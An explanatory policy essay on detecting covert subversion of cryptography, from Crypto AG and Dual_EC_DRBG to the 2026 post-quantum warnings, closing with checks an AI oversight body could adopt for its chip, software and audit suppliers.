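Inspectors who are allowed to open a device also need to know what a fault would look like. In the 1990s the Swiss federal police examined some of Crypto AG's machines and found no evidence of rigging. Around the same time, another part of the Swiss government learned that the company was selling weak machines.

### What the Swiss police could test

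The police became involved after Hans Bühler's arrest in Iran, when former employees began to accuse Crypto AG. Investigators could open a machine, compare its parts with the company's drawings, and measure whether it sent anything besides the encrypted message. These checks would have exposed a hidden transmitter. They might also have exposed the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that sent its key at the start of a transmission, if the police had examined that model and known where to look.

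Most police forces would have struggled to show that a cipher was weak, because few employ people who can work out an attack from the design, as Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli had done inside the company. Even a successful attack would not have proved a crime, because Crypto AG could have blamed an old design, as Kjell-Ove Widman did when customers complained, or an engineer's mistake.

Comparing machines would have been easier for the police than breaking their encryption. With one HC-500 from Sweden and another from Iran, they could have read out the memory chips and seen that the algorithms differed. But they could not order foreign governments to hand over cipher equipment. Crypto AG also openly sold exclusive ciphers to individual customers, so differing algorithms would have had an innocent explanation.

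The police had a similar problem with the company's ownership. They could question directors in Zug, but they would have needed help from Liechtenstein's authorities to question the holding company's lawyers, who did not know the real owners.

### From the Baltimore Sun to the leaked histories

In December 1995 Scott Shane and Tom Bowman of the Baltimore Sun published a detailed account of the rigging as part of a series on the NSA. Their sources included former employees and the minutes of the 1975 meeting with Motorola, which listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackabee, among the participants. Crypto AG denied the story. It had also sued Bühler, but settled out of court in late 1996, shortly before former engineers were due to testify.

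These accusations protected some customers. According to the Washington Post's account of the CIA history, Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia cancelled or suspended their contracts after the Bühler affair. Iran, however, soon resumed buying from the company.

Journalists could not force anybody to testify or produce documents, and Crypto AG stayed in business for more than two decades after the Sun's article. The proof came when reporters obtained the agencies' own histories. According to Crypto Museum, the reporters were Peter F. Müller and Ulrich Stoll of ZDF, Greg Miller of the Washington Post, and Fiona Endres and Nicole Vögele of Swiss television, and they worked with two historians for more than two years. The CIA had already given up the company when they published in February 2020.

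### What Swiss intelligence knew

The Swiss parliament has a small committee, the Control Delegation, that supervises the intelligence services and can see secret files. After the disclosures, it took over an investigation that the government had just begun, and it published its findings on 10 November 2020.

The delegation found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had held reliable information about Crypto AG since autumn 1993. The service knew that foreign intelligence agencies owned the company and that it exported machines with breakable ciphers. If the service had shared this with the police, the police would have known what to look for.

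The Swiss service later used what it knew to read foreign messages itself, with the agreement of the American services. The delegation concluded that this was lawful intelligence cooperation, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. But the service had kept this from its political superiors for years. Viola Amherd, the defence minister, learned of it in 2019, and the full government was told that November. According to leaked CIA papers, an earlier defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, had known in the 1990s, but he denied it.

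The delegation recommended closer political control of such operations, better record-keeping, and buying the government's own encryption from suppliers the government could check. It also criticised the government for responding to the scandal by suspending the successor companies' export licences and filing a criminal complaint, although the state itself had benefited from the operation. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

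A committee with access to secret files established in nine months what the police had missed. But its inquiry began only after journalists published the story, and it examined how Swiss officials had behaved towards Switzerland. The governments that had bought the machines had no part in it.

### NIST's new rules

Nobody at NIST is known to have wanted a weak standard. In September 2013 NIST stated that it would not deliberately weaken one, but the main worry was that the NSA had done so and NIST had been unable to tell.

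The outside experts who reviewed NIST in 2014, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, advised it to hire more specialists and depend less on the NSA. They also suggested that NIST seek a change in the law if its duty to consult the NSA got in the way of good standards. NIST revised its process for developing standards in 2016.

| What went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG | What NIST changed | What still rests on trust |
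|---|---|---|
| NIST put the NSA's authors in the acknowledgements and did not identify the source of the algorithm | It undertook to acknowledge the NSA's contributions | That officials record informal advice too |
| Nobody published where Q came from | In its post-quantum competition, submitters had to explain the origin of all constants | That the explanation is complete |
| NIST left a late paper on the bias out of its public comments | It reviews finished standards at regular intervals and accepts comments on them | That NIST acts on criticism it receives |
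| NIST had four cryptographers and relied on the NSA's evaluation | It built up its own team | That the team could find a flaw the NSA knew about and kept quiet |

The post-quantum competition was the first big test of these changes. According to Bloomberg's *NSA Says ‘No Backdoor’ for Spies in New US Encryption Scheme* (2022), the NSA entered none of its own algorithms, and a NIST spokesperson said the institute had made all the decisions internally. The NSA's mathematicians tried to break the candidates. Rob Joyce, then the agency's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg the candidates looked strong and said, "There are no backdoors."

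Outsiders cannot verify Joyce's assurance, but they depend on such assurances much less than they did in 2006. Teams from many countries designed the 69 initial submissions and had years to attack each other's work. The NSA could still be keeping quiet about a flaw that everyone else has missed, but it did not choose any constants.

The NSA still works closely with NIST. The law requires NIST to consult it, and in 2023 the two agencies published joint guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on preparing for post-quantum cryptography. A promise of openness is less useful if outsiders have to sue for records, as Daniel Bernstein did in 2022 after asking NIST for records of the NSA's role in its post-quantum cryptography competition.

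Other standards bodies distrusted the NSA's proposals after the affair. The agency published two lightweight ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013 and proposed them to ISO. Delegates from several countries, including American allies, objected that the agency had not explained the designs well enough, and the committee dropped both in 2018. A separate ISO committee approved them the same year for radio-frequency tags. Nobody has published a practical attack on either, so the first committee may have rejected two good ciphers. The approval also shows that a proposal rejected by one committee can still become a standard through another.

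### Ownership registers and whistleblowers

Switzerland has since abolished most bearer shares, the kind that helped hide Crypto AG's owners. In September 2025 its parliament voted for a federal register of companies' real owners, which is open to authorities but not to the public.

An ownership register would make a scheme like the one at Crypto AG harder, because somebody would have to file a false statement that prosecutors could later use. But it might not reveal the owner. The people filing could be as misinformed as the Munich fiduciary, which did not know about the CIA, and an intelligence agency can ask its own government not to enforce the requirement. A regulator would learn more by asking who covers a provider's losses, since the CIA had to subsidise Crypto AG in its last years.

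The engineers who saw Crypto AG's managers replace good ciphers with worse ones had nowhere safe to report it. Swiss law makes it a crime to pass business secrets to foreign governments, so an engineer who warned Egypt might have faced prosecution. In March 2020, a month after the disclosures about Crypto AG, the lower house of the Swiss parliament rejected for the second time a bill to protect private-sector whistleblowers.

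Employees of AI companies have somewhat better protection. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Neither was designed for a chip engineer in a similar position to Spörndli's in 1978, who notices that somebody has weakened a random number generator but does not know why. To help such an engineer, a channel would have to accept a purely technical complaint and pass it to somebody who could evaluate it.

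### Secret orders to vendors

A government can also order a company to provide access. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company must not reveal that it exists.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had sent Apple such a notice in January, demanding a way to obtain encrypted iCloud backups from users anywhere in the world. This included users who had switched on Advanced Data Protection, a setting under which Apple does not hold the keys. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It also appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep the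 existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users. The Home Office would not confirm or deny it.

The law required a judge to approve the first notice, but a leak, Apple's public withdrawal of the setting and pressure from Washington seem to have had more effect. A judge can assess whether a demand is necessary and proportionate, but the company opposing the order may be the only party in the proceedings that can challenge the technical forecast that an access method will stay exclusive to the government.

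Court oversight of secret orders would not have stopped either of the main historical cases. The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG, so they did not need an order to control it. According to Reuters, the NSA paid RSA Security under a contract, so the company had no order to challenge. If courts make secret orders harder to obtain, agencies may have more reason to buy cooperation instead. A rule for security providers would therefore also have to cover payments and voluntary arrangements.

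### Swiss neutrality as protection

Crypto AG's customers thought a Swiss supplier was safer than an American one, and companies still advertise on this basis. Swissinfo's *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* reports that Proton, an encrypted email company in Geneva, promotes its service as "backed by Swiss privacy laws", and that Tresorit, a cloud storage company, presents itself as immune to an American law on access to data stored abroad. Switzerland's constitution explicitly protects privacy, and the country stays out of alliances such as Five Eyes.

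The 2020 parliamentary findings weaken that argument, because Swiss intelligence cooperated with the Americans over Crypto AG without joining any alliance. Local laws can also change. In 2025 the Swiss government proposed surveillance rules that would give large internet services much the same duties as telephone companies to retain data and help investigators. These duties would apply to providers with more than a million users, or with over 100 million francs of Swiss revenue in two consecutive years.

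Beat Jans, the justice minister, argued that police need to trace communications in cases of terrorism and organised crime, and denied that this would be large-scale state surveillance. Investigators are under pressure, since reported cybercrimes almost tripled in five years to around 65,000 in 2025. But Proton said it had halted plans to invest in more infrastructure in Switzerland, and it is spreading its operations over several European countries. Another company, PrivadoVPN, moved its legal headquarters to Iceland in May 2026. Christopher Kuner, a data protection scholar quoted by Swissinfo, sees both public interest and commercial motives in such threats to leave.

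These proposals were public, so customers could object or leave, as they could with the Clipper chip. This is a considerable advantage over covert subversion. But a provider that moves from Geneva to Reykjavik only comes under a different government's power, and the move doesn't make its product easier for customers to inspect.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of American national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government as one reason. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the joint statement in which they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) compares the two statements.

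Both statements can be true. The NSA was addressing people who protect classified and military information, some of which must stay secret for decades, and it believes that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. The words "immediate and widespread" also allow for a threat that will take time to develop or that affects only a few targets.

Outsiders could not tell which reading was right, because the agencies did not name the algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods it does not approve for government use, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them. It accepted a larger version of RSA, one of the older methods, as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, sounded more worried. He wrote that he knew of an important discovery he could not discuss,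 and advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to Netzwoche's *NSA drängt auf raschen Wechsel zur Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). The experts in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

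Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the government's advice in a joint statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Their support is some reason to trust the advice, since a few of them presumably knew what the discoveries were. But they offered no evidence either, and did not say which of them had seen any.

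Following the advice was still reasonable because it required little trust in the NSA. Federal agencies already had to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030, according to MeriTalk, so the warning mainly affected the timing. The recommended algorithms also came from NIST's open competition, whereas the NSA had supplied both Dual_EC_DRBG and the assurance that it was safe. An organisation that moves early because of a false alarm wastes some money but does not give the NSA a way to decrypt its data.

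Unexplained warnings can also do harm. In August 2015 the NSA abruptly advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods, with little explanation. Cryptographers spent months debating whether the agency had found a weakness in the curves, expected a quantum computer soon, or had some other motive. People who suspect a hidden purpose may ignore good advice, and those who fear a serious weakness may rush changes that introduce new errors.

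#### Results that outsiders could review

Anthropic's theoretical attack of 30 November appeared in one of four papers on lattices, the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic had given drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group could publish its own assessment the same day. It called the attack "galactic", meaning its theoretical advantage would appear only at sizes too large to use.

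Outsiders did not have to take Anthropic's central claim on trust, because anyone with the right training, including competitors' employees, could check the algorithm. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attempts would make others trust it more.

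The review was limited. The group called its statement an initial assessment, and no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs. Anthropic also published versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This confirms that the proofs establish their formal statements but, as Martin notes, only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. A valid proof could therefore be of a statement that differs from the paper's claim. Anthropic also reported that it had tried and failed to make the attack practical, but outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know how hard it tried.

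Peer review has caught serious mistakes in this field. In April 2024, a researcher posted a quantum attack on lattice problems that alarmed cryptographers. Within eight days, two others independently found an error that invalidated it. Schneier (2024) praised this in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* as peer review working exactly as it should. If an agency had kept the paper secret and acted on it, the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

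Some critics say Anthropic handled the timing badly. Researchers learned of the finding around a workshop in mid-November, and for two weeks rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. The companies did not correct the rumours. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the silence "a clown show" in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

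An earlier disclosure had gone more smoothly. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering. The company had told the designers in June, and they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic did not have to weigh the value of publishing against the risk to users who would need years to replace it.

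#### Who should see a dangerous result

The discoveries behind the NSA's warning may be of that more dangerous kind. Publishing a practical attack on a common method before people can replace it would help criminals and hostile states. That is a good reason to keep the attack secret temporarily, but it leaves open who decides how long the secrecy lasts.

*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 4 December 2026) summarises reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Further work would be done only by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. According to the article, the NSA has also been using AI to test cryptographic standards for months and keeps the results to itself.

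If the reports are right, the NSA may have had good reasons for its request. But it also breaks foreign governments' encryption, so it might prefer to leave some weaknesses unfixed. The arrangement would also let it see the companies' findings before anyone who only defends systems. The US government has an interagency procedure for deciding whether to tell vendors about flaws it knows of. The published rules allow exceptions, for example where the government has signed a non-disclosure agreement with a private partner.

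The AI companies would also have to keep any unpublished attack secret. CBS News points out that such companies have recently proved easy to hack, so someone might steal it. The public would then keep using a broken method that both the NSA and the thief could exploit.

Hours before Anthropic released its papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI, NIST and other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Such a briefing could establish whether the warning matched the evidence if the members brought cryptographers with the necessary clearance. Otherwise, they would have to take the agencies' word for it.

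An independent panel could do this job more regularly. Its members would see an undisclosed attack, confirm that it works, and set a date by which the finder must publish it or explain to the panel why they haven't. The review group already resembles such a panel, but it has no legal right to see anything and depends on companies to share their results.

### Checks for an AI oversight body

An AI oversight body could adopt most of these checks for the chips, software, proof systems and auditors it relies on.

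| Check | What the body would require | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist inspection | Its own cryptographers and chip engineers examine designs and choose samples at random | Salaries and access to trade secrets | The regulator, by refusing to accept a provider's certificates |
| Explained designs | Providers publish the origin of every constant and name everyone who contributed | Little money, but some delay | The standards body |
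| Open correction | Anyone can report a flaw in a finished standard, and the body must publish a reply | Staff time spent on weak complaints | Courts or a parliamentary committee, if the body does not reply |
| Ownership checks | Providers declare their owners, funders and large government contracts | Lost privacy, and fewer small suppliers | Financial regulators and prosecutors |
| Protected reporting | Employees can send technical concerns directly to the body | Investigations of honest mistakes | Labour courts |
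| Control of secret orders | A provider tells a security-cleared judge or panel about orders and payments that affect its product | Possible harm to legitimate investigations | Courts, but only within one country |
| Embargo panel | Independent experts see undisclosed attacks and limit how long they stay secret | Risk of leaks | Legislation, or a contract with the AI companies |

Specialists would probably be the body's largest direct expense. Ten at US$300,000 each would cost US$3 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a large training run. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because AI companies and intelligence agencies want the same people. NIST's experience with Dual_EC_DRBG suggests that the body should hire them before it has to approve anything.

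Security providers and standards bodies could start explaining their designs and correcting errors openly right away, because both take few resources. They work best for standards and proof systems, where outsiders can study everything that matters, and much less well for a sealed chip.

An oversight body needs penalties large enough for a provider to notice. In the European Union, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has no such power over a chip maker that supplies those developers with faulty attestations, unless the chip maker also falls under another law. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors but has no legal force. A regulator without its own penalties could still require developers to buy only from providers that accept its rules, as NIST's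 certification rule required companies to use the default points in Dual_EC_DRBG.

A regulator cannot enforce much against its own country's intelligence agency. A court or a parliamentary committee may be able to, if the law gives it access to secret files and it has technical staff. Another government cannot punish the agency, but it can refuse to accept certificates from the provider. An agreement between rival states could let either side refuse them without first proving sabotage. However, a state could then invent a suspicion to get out of the agreement.

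The Swiss case also suggests requiring an intelligence service to tell a cleared committee when it learns that a foreign or domestic agency controls a provider. Few countries have such a requirement. The committee could then instruct the regulator, without giving a reason, to stop relying on that provider. A sudden change might alert the agency in control, and the intelligence service could lose its source. The regulator could reduce this risk by replacing providers on a fixed schedule, so that the committee could have one dropped at the next routine change. However, the regulator would have to pay for new contracts and inspections each time, and it would keep using a compromised provider until the next change.
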